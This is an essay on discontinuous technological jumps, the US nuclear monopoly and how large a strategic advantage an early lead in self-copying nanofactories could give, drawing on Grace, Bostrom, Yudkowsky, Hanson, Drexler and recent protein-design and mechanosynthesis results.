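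*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps in the trends it examined: the Pyramid of Djoser, the giant steamship Great Eastern, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the first intercontinental missile, a high-temperature superconductor and nuclear weapons. About a third of the trends contained at least one such event. The two trends related to AI, in chess and image recognition, contained no substantial jump.

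Nuclear weapons were thousands of years ahead of their trend, compared with about 400 years for the Great Eastern. Over roughly a thousand years, the power of explosives per kilogram had doubled twice, from half that of TNT to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons added about eleven more doublings, which would have taken over 5,000 years at the old pace. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates about 7,000 years from more detailed data, or more than 3,000 under other assumptions about the earlier trend.

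Thresholds produced some of the other jumps. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could already fly at about the speed of a fast ocean liner, and later planes steadily gained speed and range. These gains did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When one did so in 1919, it was about four times as fast as the best liner.

Progress often stayed fast after a jump. Fifteen of the trends changed pace sharply, and in fourteen of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Nuclear weapons went from about 25 kilotons (the energy of 25,000 tons of TNT) to 25 megatons in less than ten years, another thousandfold increase. Grace thinks the pattern needs further checking. If it holds, a follower who reaches the leader's first version may find the leader already far beyond it.

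### Whether the choice of measure creates the jump

Measured by cost per ton of explosive power, the atomic bomb hardly looks like a jump. AI Impacts estimates that in 1946 an additional bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars. Dividing the cost of the Manhattan Project among the first nine bombs gives $111,000 per ton. TNT cost about $10,500 per ton, not counting the casing and other parts of a conventional bomb. A 2013 American plan for 3,000 nuclear weapons comes to about $400 per ton. The estimates are rough, and the 2013 plan may include refurbished weapons, but by this measure the bomb resembles other inventions that began as poor value and improved.

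A reader of *Observed patterns* objected that this kind of comparison can make any jump disappear, because every invention continues an earlier trend on some measure. The reader thought energy per kilogram was the important measure for the bomb, since it determined the strategic situation after the war. In the early twentieth century, someone could have predicted the power of nuclear weapons from the masses of atoms, but not from the trend in explosives.

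How far ahead a technology was also depends on the assumed shape of the trend. The Great Eastern was 400 years ahead of the trend if ships had been growing linearly or exponentially. But the size of British warships had been following something closer to the hyperbolic curve C/(T − t), which grows without limit as t approaches T. If ships in general were on that curve, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

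Later in the 2021 discussion with Christiano and Yudkowsky, Ajeya Cotra suggested a way to choose a measure without knowing the answer in advance. She explained that Christiano expects smooth progress on things that many people are trying hard to improve, such as the cost of travelling a mile, but not on things hardly anyone works on, such as the height of a flight. The AI Impacts data fit this fairly well. Features of individual products, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps per trend, including less certain jumps, while all other measures averaged 0.7. Yudkowsky had said earlier in the discussion that he did not think bridge lengths or atomic weapons had anything to do with how AI would develop.

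The useful measure of a lead is the one that determines what the leader can do to a rival. Energy per kilogram is a good candidate, because it let a single aircraft destroy a city. Cost also mattered, because it limited how many bombs the leader could build.

### The race in dates

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) lists when countries first achieved six technologies that the superpowers considered strategically important. The last column gives his estimate of the gap between the leader and the nearest follower.

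| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Britain | France | China | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 1952 | 1960 | 1964 | 49 |
| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1957 | 1968 | 1967 | 36 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1971 | 1965 | 1970 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | – | – | 2003 | 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1968 | 1985 | 1971 | 4 |
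| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 1979 | 1985 | 2007 | 60 |

The choice of milestone can change the length of a lead and even which country held it. The 36-month gap is measured to the full Soviet hydrogen bomb of 1955 rather than the 1953 device, which got only part of its energy from fusion. Bostrom's dates put the United States slightly ahead in intercontinental missiles, probably because he counts missiles in service, but Grace dates the first successful test to August 1957, when the Soviet Union launched its R-7.

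The American lead over the Soviet Union shrank between the atomic bomb and the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The order among later countries also changed. China tested an atomic bomb four years after France but a hydrogen bomb a year before it. China took three years to get from one to the other, while the United States took seven.

China first tested an atomic bomb 19 years after the United States did, and India 29 years after. Bostrom's full list has only ten countries with atomic bombs by 2006, and the dates for two of them are uncertain. The lead over the nearest rival doesn't show how long most of the world went without the bomb.

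Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical for projects of this kind. Gaps used to be far longer. China kept silk production to itself for over two thousand years. In the twentieth century, secrecy could still delay rivals for a while, even when an idea needed no factories. British government cryptographers knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a key, in the early 1970s. Academics discovered them independently and published them in 1976 and 1978. Bostrom doubts that gaps will shrink to nothing, because a rival that has been working on a worse approach may need many months to switch, even if it can watch the leader closely.

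### How the Soviet Union caught up

Spying, public information, proof that an invention worked, and fear of being left behind helped many of the followers in these races. Bostrom doesn't estimate how many months each one saved them. The four are hard to separate in the Soviet case because they all operated at once.

After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible, so the Soviet leadership could commit to a very expensive programme without fearing that a bomb might not work. Spies in the Manhattan Project supplied technical information that could save Soviet scientists from following dead ends, but the Soviet Union still had to repeat much of the industrial work. About 90% of the Manhattan Project's cost went on building plants and producing nuclear material, and most of the roughly 130,000 people it employed at its peak were construction workers or plant operators.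 The Soviet state could direct labour and money on that scale.

British scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, yet Britain tested its first bomb three years after the Soviet Union did. This suggests that knowing how to build a bomb saved much less time without a large, urgent programme to use that knowledge.

Bostrom compares a follower to a cyclist who rides in the leader's slipstream and loses that help after falling too far behind. The Soviet Union had enough physicists and industry to use what it learned. Many other countries also knew after 1945 that a bomb was possible but could do little with that knowledge.

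### What the monopoly was worth

By the end of its tests at Bikini Atoll in the summer of 1946, the United States had built nine atomic bombs and detonated five, according to a count by Chuck Hansen that AI Impacts cites. The remaining four, at about 20 kilotons each, had a combined yield equivalent to about 80,000 tons of TNT. The stockpile grew over the following years, so the United States was best armed towards the end of its nuclear monopoly, when it had the least time left to exploit that monopoly.

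Some people at the time wanted to exploit the US lead. The mathematician John von Neumann advocated a surprise attack on the Soviet Union, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested using a nuclear ultimatum to establish a world government.

Readers of Katja Grace's summary of Bostrom's chapter disagreed about whether an attack would have worked. One thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities in the first year and replacing its bombs before the Soviet Union recovered. If so, the monopoly was a decisive strategic advantage that the United States chose not to use. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a very large part of its territory and army, and most of its manufacturing capacity, to Germany. It also had a good air force and anti-aircraft defences, and the United States had to deliver its bombs by plane. Losing a few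 cities might only have prompted the Soviet Union to overrun the rest of Europe.

The second argument seems stronger for 1946, because there were so few bombs then, than for 1949. A third reader pointed out that a government might decline even a promising gamble. The United States would probably not have attacked if the chances of world dominance and destruction had been equal, though a less cautious actor might have. Grace added that even if the whole country could have dominated the world this way, any small group within it would have struggled to.

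Without a war, the monopoly gave the United States only limited influence over its main rival. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international agency. The Soviet Union, still three years from its first test, refused because it expected the other members to outvote it.

The United States could not quickly turn its technological lead into overwhelming force, because each additional bomb required scarce material from plants that had taken years to build. A country with the same design that could produce bombs much faster would have been far more dangerous in the first year of a monopoly.

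## What a week's lead in self-copying nanofactories would be worth

After 1945 the United States had a working bomb design but needed large plants to build a stockpile. Molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of making products, including more factories, by placing molecules with atomic precision, might remove that kind of delay. If one small factory could build a second, and the two could then build two more, a group that started a week before its rivals might soon have far more factories than they did.

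### Assemblers and nanofactories

In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman suggested that machines might make smaller machines, which would make still smaller ones, down to the scale of atoms. The American engineer Eric Drexler worked out a chemical version of the idea around 1980 and made it famous in a 1986 book, later revised as *Engines of Creation 2.0*. Drexler contrasts molecular technology, which would handle atoms one by one, with bulk technology, which moves them "in unruly herds" and includes everything from chipped flint to silicon chips.

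The central device is the assembler, a programmable machine smaller than most living cells that would hold reactive molecules in position until they bonded to the object being built. The Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, a book chapter from an organisation Drexler co-founded, compares the technology to an automated factory a million times smaller than an ordinary one and a million times faster. A tiny arm can make more movements per second because each movement is so short. *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* describes how many such devices could work together as a nanofactory to make products big enough for people to use. Nobody has built a nanofactory, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) noted that experts disagreed about whether anyone could.

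Living things copy themselves all the time. A potato contains intricate molecular machinery yet costs less than a dollar a pound, because potatoes make more potatoes, as MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* points out. An assembler that could copy itself would be cheap for the same reason, and so would anything it made. The Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* says people tend to laugh at the idea of a compact machine that copies itself, partly because an ordinary factory is much bigger than its products and a car plant cannot make another car plant.

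Output also grows exponentially when every copy makes more copies. Drexler's best-known calculation, quoted at length in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), starts with a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms a second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. After ten hours there are 36 copies if only the original works, but almost 69 billion if every copy also makes copies. The copies would weigh a ton in less than a day and more than the Earth in less than two, if they did not run out of chemicals long before.

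Drexler thought the effects could arrive suddenly, partly because engineers can use known science to design a machine before anyone has the tools to build it, which he called design-ahead. By the time the first assembler worked, they might have years of designs ready to build. He believed a replicator could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, since bombs need rare isotopes and elaborate equipment, while a replicator could start as a speck of common elements. Bombs can only destroy, but he thought a leading power could use nanomachines and AI to infiltrate, seize and govern a territory or the whole world.

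### Computing, the bomb or a local cascade

*Total Nano Domination*, an essay by Yudkowsky from his 2008 debate with Hanson, describes three ways nanotechnology might develop. It might progress like computing, with many countries contributing and none gaining a large lead. It might be like the Manhattan Project, in which one country spent a huge amount to gain a large and perhaps temporary advantage. Or a small group might use each improvement to make the next one faster and get far ahead of everyone else.

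Computers help people design better computers, yet no country used them to take over the world. One reader objected that Britain's Colossus code-breaking machines had been decisive in the Second World War, but they helped Britain read German messages and did little to help it build the next computer, so the advantage did not compound.

Yudkowsky attributes this to computing firms' dependence on outsiders. In 2008 a group writing better software still had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a power company. If it kept its improvements secret, its suppliers could not use them to make chips and electricity better or cheaper. If a firm makes half of its inputs itself, measured by cost, and becomes ten times as efficient at making them, its total costs fall by only 45%. The same gain would cut the costs of a firm that makes 99% of its inputs by about 89%.

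A mature nanofactory would be at the far end of that range. It could build its own solar cells for energy and take raw materials from its surroundings, using atoms as ready-made parts. A group that owned one could therefore grow with little help from the rest of the economy.

### How much a factory can grow in a week

Yudkowsky imagines a hundred groups working on self-copying machines, with one group succeeding a week before the others. The value of that week depends on how quickly the machines double. If the leader and a follower both grow exponentially at the same rate, the leader will always have more machines by the factor it grows in a week, which is 2^(7/d) for a doubling time of d days.

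| Doubling time | Leader's factories for each one the follower has |
|---|---|
| Six months | 1.03 |
| One month | 1.2 |
| One week | 2 |
| One day | 128 |
| Six hours | 270 million |
| One hour | about 4 followed by 50 zeros |

Freitas and Merkle estimate that an ordinary machine shop or industrial park would take months to a year to reproduce itself. At that speed, a week's lead gives a few per cent more capacity. A millionfold expansion takes about 20 doublings, or 2 to 20 years, and the factory may be obsolete by then, so investors have little reason to fund one. A nanofactory that copied itself in 1,000 seconds would complete 20 doublings in less than six hours.

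If nanofactories double daily, a week's lead gives the leader 128 times the follower's capacity, but this may still be very little material. If the first nanofactory weighs a kilogram, the leader has 128 kilograms of nanofactory after a week. It also has to stop copying to make anything else. If it copies for six days and makes weapons on the seventh, it has 64 kilograms of weapons when the follower's first factory starts work. The leader would need about six weeks of doubling to make two billion tonnes of material in a day, about as much as the world's steel industry makes in a year.

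Suppose all 99 other groups succeed a week after the leader, with factories of the same size. They then have 99 factories between them, so the leader owns 56% of the world's total. This would be a strong position but not a decisive strategic advantage, because a coalition of the other groups could come close to matching it.

### When energy runs out before the week does

The table's figure for hourly doubling is impossible. One kilogram would grow to more than the mass of the Earth in under four days, and energy would run short much earlier. Drexler estimated that the methods he thought likely to be used first would take about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product. After 27 hours, the leader would have about 134,000 tonnes of nanofactory, and doubling it in the next hour would take roughly as much power as all the world's power stations supply. To supply that power, solar cells that convert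 a fifth of average sunlight would have to cover an area about the size of Portugal.

Exponential growth would therefore end on the second day, more than five days before the follower began. After that, the leader's growth would depend on how much land and power it could obtain. The follower would soon reach the same limit unless the leader had already taken most of what was available. A week's lead would be valuable for seizing territory, but the leader could not do that without being noticed.

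The nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas had done a similar calculation in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000) for a worst case in which nanorobots feed on living things and copy themselves out of control. He calculated that a single robot that copies itself every 100 seconds could convert the biosphere into more robots in about two hours if nothing got in its way. Wind would need nearly a month to carry the robots around the world from one place, but only about three days from a hundred evenly spaced places.

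Waste heat sets a tighter limit. If the robots keep the Earth's average surface temperature below 27°C, their exponential growth ends when they have consumed 0.001% of living matter. After that, because the Earth can shed only so much heat a day, only a fixed mass of robots can form each day, and each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. The remaining 17 doublings take about seven months, instead of less than half an hour at the original speed. Keeping the warming to about 4°C, near what Freitas thought climatologists would notice at once, would stretch the whole process to about 20 months.

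Freitas was studying an ecological disaster, but the same limit would apply to a race. Once growth depends on a fixed supply of energy, a week's lead is worth only a week's output. If both projects have equal supplies, the absolute gap stays the same and the capability ratio falls towards 1. Yudkowsky had a faster case in mind, citing Freitas for the claim that some replicators could spread through the Earth in two days. He thought even that estimate rested on very cautious assumptions.

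### Why more factories may not mean better weapons

Yudkowsky then argued against his own scenario. A group with billions of self-copying machines would still have to design weapons, surveillance or some other means of controlling other people. He thought a week might be far too short for this unless others had already published complete, tested designs for weapons that the machines could build.

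Software gives an idea of how much work designing nanotechnology could take. Programmers control every bit in a computer and can copy a finished program at almost no cost, yet writing programs still takes millions of people. Yudkowsky found Drexler's book *Nanosystems* suitably cautious except about debugging. In his reading, Drexler assumed that a failed component would fail visibly, immediately and without side effects. Yudkowsky gave the difficulty of design as his main reason for thinking nanotechnology might arrive gradually.

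Hanson had made a similar point in a 1996 message to a mailing list. He agreed that nanotechnology would help produce better nanotechnology, but said this didn't imply that it would change quickly. People would still have to imagine, test, tune and sell very complex machines. The Foresight Institute's *The first nanofactories* compares the owner of an advanced nanofactory to someone in 1946 who receives an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer with no software and has to enter programs in binary through switches.

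The best answer to this objection is design-ahead, in which engineers prepare designs and test some of them by simulation before they have a nanofactory. The outcome of the race may depend on how well this works. Simulation would miss some faults that appear only when a real machine runs, and weapons have to work against an opponent who is trying to defeat them. A leader that already had reliable designs could build an arsenal with a week of copying, but one with untested designs might spend the week finding faults in its first weapon.

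AI could also shorten the testing. According to the Foresight article, fairly capable AI is likely to exist before working nanofactories and to speed up product design. The size of the lead would then depend on who had the better AI as well as who had the first factory.

### Machines that make most of their own parts

Yudkowsky also questioned whether any group would suddenly acquire self-copying machines a week before the rest. A machine might make 25%, 50%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive computer chip from elsewhere. If twenty-five countries are racing and sharing some of their results, there is no point at which one has self-copying machines and the others have nothing. By the time one country's machines can build themselves from materials in the environment, many other countries may have machines that build themselves from purified chemicals. Those countries would also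 still have nuclear missiles, which Yudkowsky thought would deter an attack with crude nanotechnology.

A machine's self-manufacture share is the fraction of its own parts that it can make. Suppose bought parts are the only cost and every part has the same price. A machine with a share of s then costs 1 − s times as much as one made entirely of bought parts, so a fixed budget yields 1/(1 − s) times as many machines. That is twice as many at 50%, 10 times as many at 90% and 100 times as many at 99%. At 100%, money no longer limits the number of machines.

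Engineers worked on this problem when they studied factories for the Moon. They call the share of itself that a factory can make its "closure", and the parts it can't make "vitamin parts", because people can reproduce but have to get vitamin C from food. Freitas and Merkle report that several studies of space manufacturing found 90–96% closure achievable. At 96%, rockets would have to carry only 1/25 as much material from Earth.

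By this calculation, countries with partly self-copying machines could have enormous numbers of them before anyone built a fully self-copying one. A rival whose machines were 99% self-copying, and who could buy the missing parts for 1,000 more machines a day, would build 7,000 in a week. If a laboratory started that week with one fully self-copying machine and the number doubled daily, it would have 128 by the end.

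### Whether the last step is a threshold

A week's lead is worth more if the leader already has a large stock of machines when it becomes able to make 100% of their parts. Suppose two countries each have 10,000 machines and can each buy enough parts to build 1,000 more a day. One of them then learns to make the last part. If its machines double daily, it has 1.28 million after a week, while the other country, which still depends on deliveries of parts, has 17,000.

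The last step, from 99% to 100%, therefore removes a limit on growth, though it hardly changes what a country can do immediately. How much it matters depends on whether the missing parts are the scarcest input. If the rival can buy as many chips as it wants, both countries may run out of energy or materials first, and the leader would gain little by making its own chips. If a supplier refuses to sell, only the country at 100% can keep building machines.

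Reaching 100% may also be very hard. According to a NASA study that Freitas co-edited in 1980, engineers who add a machine to make a missing part may find that the new machine contains other parts the factory can't make. Microchips are usually the last parts still missing. Freitas and Merkle calculate that a chip-making machine might weigh 35,000 times as much as the chips inside it and take 24 days to make its own weight in chips. Conventional factories might therefore spend a long time at 90% or 96%, which would give followers time to respond.

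Freitas and Merkle doubt that Yudkowsky's argument for a gradual arrival applies to nanofactories. Drexler's proposed assembler arm has about four million atoms but only about 50 parts, and it could process its own mass in around four seconds. If such arms can make one of their own parts, they can probably make most of the others by the same process. A single advance in chemistry might then take a laboratory's arms from making a small share of their own parts to making nearly 100%. This weakens Yudkowsky's argument, because his steps from 25% to 99% look more like how a conventional factory improves.

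Growth also depends on reliability. As in a nuclear chain reaction, each nanofactory must produce more than one successor on average. The Foresight article predicts that early nanofactories will be expensive and temperamental, and "very lucky to replicate themselves before they break down". If each makes an average of 0.9 copies before it fails, a population of 1,000 shrinks to about five after fifty generations. At 1.1 copies, it grows to about 117,000. Two laboratories with very similar machines could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold. One of Yudkowsky's readers added that the first machines would probably copy themselves only under carefully controlled conditions, so they might work in a laboratory long before they worked outdoors.

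### Races when a technology absorbs its own supply chain

Yudkowsky accepted that nanotechnology could arrive without giving any country a sudden advantage. But he concluded that races become less stable as a technology takes over more of its own supply chain, even if everyone starts out roughly equal.

Yudkowsky's example is a laboratory that finds a way to make batteries 50% better. Today, such a discovery is usually just a news story, because a company has to build a new plant before it can sell the battery, and many promising designs prove too expensive or difficult to manufacture. He imagines a world with nanofactories in which the head of a country's defence agency tells engineers and intelligence officers that all of a rival's weapons will contain the new battery in five minutes, and asks them how this affects the balance of power. He then considers software copies of human researchers,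 whose improvements would also speed up research.

The danger comes from manufacturing speeding up much more than copying does. If a rival needs one year to copy the design of a new weapon that takes five years to manufacture, it has time to respond. If manufacturing takes five minutes instead, the leader can deploy the weapon everywhere before the rival understands it. In terms of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, the attack time has fallen far below the lag.

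*Nanotechnology and International Security*, by the physicist Mark Gubrud, reaches a similar conclusion. Gubrud argues that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but that self-copying production would make a confrontation between roughly equal powers unstable, because each would feel pressure to begin a full-scale military build-up first. Deterrence might also weaken. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that a country with self-copying factories has less reason to fear the destruction of its industry. If it loses 999 out of every 1,000 factories and the rest double daily, it can replace the lost factories in ten days, though not the people killed.

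Expecting a lead could be dangerous before anyone has one. Yudkowsky asked what would happen to nuclear deterrence if American intelligence predicted that Russia would have self-copying machines within a year, or if Russia predicted the same of the United States. A government that believed a week's lead would decide everything might attack months before either country had the machines, even if the belief was wrong.

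Fast manufacturing would help followers too. After its spies stole atomic bomb designs, the Soviet Union still needed years of construction. A follower that stole one working nanofactory could use it to make as many more as its energy supply allowed. In a passage that the Foresight article quotes and disputes, the futurist Michael Anissimov predicted that the first model might become one of the most widely distributed, because each copy could make more. The lead could become overwhelming very quickly if the owner kept the factory and its designs secret, but it could disappear almost as quickly if they leaked.

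Trade could also keep any one group from getting far ahead. Yudkowsky allowed that a 50% improvement might not compound much if each group got most of its research from outside. But he thought any group that shared its advances would have to trust that its partners were not holding something back, and the temptation to hold back grows with the value of a short lead.

The Foresight article is more optimistic. It predicts that the major nuclear powers will develop nanotechnology fastest, and argues that they have no reason to upset an international order that suits them. It also predicts that defensive machines will be in place by the time anyone builds a dust-sized assassin. This is plausible if improvements arrive over decades, as they did with computers, but harder to rely on if a new weapon can spread in minutes, because defenders need time to recognise it and design a response.

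Drexler later put more emphasis on how abundance could reduce conflict. In writing that Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler argues that states would no longer have a vital interest in resources that had stopped being scarce, or in export markets they no longer needed. That would remove some motives for war, but states would still fear a neighbour whose arsenal could grow 128-fold in a week. Hanson's main objection was to an earlier step in Yudkowsky's argument. He doubted that any group could make so much for itself while the rest of the world divided the work among specialists.

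## Whether one project could build nanotechnology alone

Nine years before his debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson questioned forecasts of autarky, or economic self-sufficiency. In *Dreams of Autarky* (1999), he argued that people who forecast radical change tend to imagine technologies and communities that hardly depend on anyone else. If Hanson is right, no group is likely to own a factory that makes everything it needs, and a week's lead in nanofactories would be worth much less.

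### Hanson's case against self-sufficiency

A modern factory buys parts from distant factories, which buy their materials from other places, because the gains from specialisation far exceed the cost of transport. A living cell makes most of what it needs, and most small tribes did too until a few centuries ago. Hanson suspected that people still picture the future as self-sufficient in this way.

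Progress depends on outsiders too. Hanson noted that smaller computer chips keep getting harder to design, and that a richer world can afford to spend more on the problem. When regions were isolated, the smaller ones grew more slowly. He used the term "local singularity" for a small group suddenly outgrowing everyone else. The group would need a technology that it could advance through its own research alone and that was powerful enough to take over the world. Hanson wrote that no such technology had yet appeared.

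Hanson applied the same reasoning to "genie nanotech", a refrigerator-sized factory that could turn a digital design and a few standard chemicals into any product, including another factory. When he wrote, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and manufacturing equipment for about 5%. Control over atoms would directly reduce only the cost of the equipment, so if the equipment became free and nothing else changed, the economy would save about 5% of its output. To save much more, a single device would have to automate all of manufacturing, including quality control and recovery from errors, which he thought required far better AI than anyone had. His figures leave out new products, and an army that could make a thousand times as many weapons would gain much more than 5%.

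Hanson accepted that self-sufficiency was physically possible but expected it to be a poor choice. Small isolated groups are becoming more capable, but so are small groups that trade, and the trading groups remain far ahead.

One of his forecasts now looks wrong. He suspected that software might become collectively much smarter than people long before any single program could pass for a human in conversation. Today's language models are single programs with very broad knowledge. But companies need chips, electricity and text from many other producers to train them, which fits his view of interdependence.

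### Five scenarios for manufacturing

In *Five Nanotech Social Scenarios*, Hanson started with a conservative scenario and added one assumption at a time, so each scenario is less likely than the one before.

In Hanson's "Atomic Precision" scenario, manufacturers can put some atoms where they want them, but their plants need not be general, small, cheap or automated. These manufacturers might make better computers, sensors and medical implants, but nothing in the scenario gives one producer an unusual advantage.

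"General Plants" adds factories that can each make many kinds of product from fewer kinds of input. General-purpose computers replaced most specialised signal processors because they were cheap to mass-produce and easy to reprogram, though the specialised processors were faster and used less energy. General plants would have to replace specialised factories in the same way. They might still be large and employ people. Companies could vary their products more, change them faster and make them near their customers, so production would tend to spread out.

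In "Local Production", the factories are small enough to stand in or near homes, and they diagnose and repair almost all their own faults. Hobbyists could design products, and people could share or steal designs. But any company that owned the technical standards would have a commanding position, as Intel and Microsoft did with personal computers. One or two firms could therefore take much of the profit even if factories were everywhere.

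"Over-Capacity" assumes that these plants are so fast and cheap that they usually sit idle, as home computers do. Most of a product's cost would then come from design, marketing and regulation, as with software and music. Extra plants would give a leader little advantage over rivals with idle plants, but better designs could be worth a great deal.

Only the "Self-Reproduction" scenario, in which a plant can copy itself in much less than a year, gives the first company or military power to achieve it a large and sudden cost advantage. The size of the advantage depends on what plants cost just before self-copying arrives. If a plant costs $1 million and self-copying reduces this to $1,000, the leader pays a thousandth of what its rivals pay. If partly self-copying machines have already brought the price down to $2,000, the leader pays half of what its rivals pay. How sudden the advantage is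 depends on the copying time, the leader's head start and whether anyone has designed products that exploit cheap plants.

Hanson also doubted that nanotechnology would generally make production local. *Seq Rerun Whither Manufacturing*, which summarises a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, says that the location of production depends on how the advantages of large scale compare with the disadvantages. In the discussion of that post, Hanson added that large plants are easier to monitor. If only three shipyards can build the best ships, inspectors need to watch only three places. A reader replied that a government might find it easier to keep a secret in one large company than among a thousand small ones.

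### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky thought the need for trade depended on the technology, since a nanofactory could supply its own parts and energy. In *Total Nano Domination*, he guessed that nobody could have used a single modern computer to take over the world in 1950, because there were no chip factories to make more. But the owner of one nanofactory and a library of finished designs might succeed, because the nanofactory could copy itself.

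One of Hanson's readers asked why such a group would refuse to use outside resources at all. The reader was more worried about companies like Google, which use everyone else's technology but don't share everything they build with it. Hanson's argument is weaker against a company like this, because the company still benefits from the world's division of labour and gives up only the money it could have made by selling its private technology.

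Specialisation can also happen inside a factory. Foresight Institute's *Limited expensive nanofactories* discusses the objection, based on Adam Smith's account of pin-making, that simple specialised machines are cheaper and faster than general ones. In reply, it suggests that someone with two small nanofactories should use them to build one twice as big and complex, with room for specialised production lines. This answers part of Hanson's case, but one group would still have to design all the production lines.

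### Drexler's route through proteins

Yudkowsky's reply is about a mature nanofactory. Whether one group could build one before everyone else depends on how it is built, and researchers have pursued two main methods.

In 1981, Drexler proposed a route to nanotechnology that begins with designing proteins. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into particular shapes, and cells make them by following genetic instructions. If engineers could design chains that folded into chosen shapes, they could use cells to make machine parts. The parts would form machines that hold reactive molecules in position, and these machines would build the next generation from stronger materials.

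Protein design turned out to be very hard. *Protein engineering*, a 2026 status report, notes that there are about 10^130 possible chains of 100 amino acids, and the designer has to find one that folds into a single useful structure. Designs from the late 1980s typically drifted between several loose shapes. In 1997, Mayo and colleagues used a computer to choose a protein's side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another.

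Drexler argues in *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* that AI has removed this obstacle after forty years of disappointing progress. He credits AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and newer models that design them. He still says a long chain of developments remains, with several more generations of materials and devices after the first protein machines.

Recent results support him on the design of parts. *De novo design of protein nanoparticles with integrated functional motifs*, published in early 2026, describes 34 new particles that assemble themselves from designed proteins. Images of several particles matched the designs almost exactly, and a vaccine made with the method produced a strong immune response in mice. *Proteo-R1* (2026) is a protein-design model from Stanford. Its developers start from the position that the field has already reached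 "atomic-level fidelity", but they think existing models still generate shapes without identifying which parts of a protein matter for its function.

Machines with moving parts are less advanced. In 2022, *Rotory proteins designed from scratch*, from the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design, announced axles and rotors that cells could make. The parts fitted together and turned, but had no power source. A thesis from the same university, *De Novo Design of Light-Powered Protein Motor Domains*, describes protein switches that could turn light into motion. In October 2025, Rosetta Commons' *De-novo design of a random protein walker* reported six designed walkers that moved along protein fibres a few thousandths of a millimetre long. They wandered at random, and those with more feet moved faster.

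*Clocked stepping of an artificial protein walker along a DNA track* (2026) describes a protein that steps along DNA in a chosen direction while the experimenters control the timing from outside. Natural motors don't need this control, because they draw on chemical energy and coordinate their own steps. According to the paper, no designed molecular machine has matched natural motors in speed, efficiency and ability to keep going.

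The walkers are weaker evidence for Drexler's claim about AI than the nanoparticles are. The 2025 team used Rosetta, a design program that existed long before AlphaFold. AI has made it much easier to design a protein with a particular shape, but progress has been slower on the separate problem of getting several moving parts to work together.

Some researchers build with DNA instead. In DNA origami, short strands fold a long strand into a planned shape. *DNA Origami Pushes Nanotechnology Toward Smarter Medicine and Electronics* (Dam, 2026) reports uses in sensors, drug delivery and electronics, but the structures are still hard to keep stable and mass-produce.

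### Placing atoms with a probe

The other route is to put atoms in place mechanically, without using proteins. A scanning tunnelling microscope holds a fine needle so close to a surface that a current crosses the gap, which lets the operator map individual atoms and push them around. In 1990 researchers at IBM published an image of their company's initials written in xenon atoms. But they had only slid these atoms across a surface. To build a solid object, a machine has to form strong chemical bonds in chosen places.

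The chemist Richard Smalley doubted that any machine could do this reliably. He argued that a tool would need too many "fingers" to control all the nearby atoms, and that atoms would stick to the tool when it was supposed to release them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed separate fingers for each atom. His machines would position whole reactive molecules and let their shape and restricted movement determine which bonds formed.

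For years, practical results seemed to support the critics. Freitas and Merkle started a collaboration in the early 2000s to build diamond structures mechanically, with commercial nanofactories planned for 2030. In an early simulation, one proposed tool failed to deposit its pair of carbon atoms four times out of five, though a later simulation gave better results. The physicist Philip Moriarty began experiments at the University of Nottingham in 2008. After ten months on diamond, his team had only a few blurry images of the surface, so it switched to silicon. Thirty-three years after the xenon letters, Moriarty pointed out that nobody had used a probe to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

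Work at CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa has since weakened the claim that this route has stalled. The company's researchers, who include Freitas and Merkle, reversed the microscope's usual arrangement by moving a flat silicon chip above a surface dotted with tall molecules. Each molecule serves as both needle and tool. Chemists make these molecules to a known design, whereas the exact shape of a metal needle's tip is often uncertain.

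To add carbon, the operator uses a voltage to remove an iodine atom that protects the tool's pair of carbon atoms. The operator then lines the tool up with a chosen site, turns the voltage off and brings the surfaces together in tiny steps. When they separate, the carbon usually stays on the chip.

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed nine pairs of carbon atoms in an X and joined pairs into four-atom chains. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) worked on bare silicon, where the original tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They replaced one germanium atom in the tool with carbon and shortened the tool's legs. The new tool removed silicon every time, and they used it to take out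 about ten atoms in sequence. The table also includes a 2025 result on removing hydrogen, reported in Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*.

| Operation | Successes | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a hydrogen atom | 27 | 28 | 96% |
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 | 197 | 93% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 | 73 | 97% |
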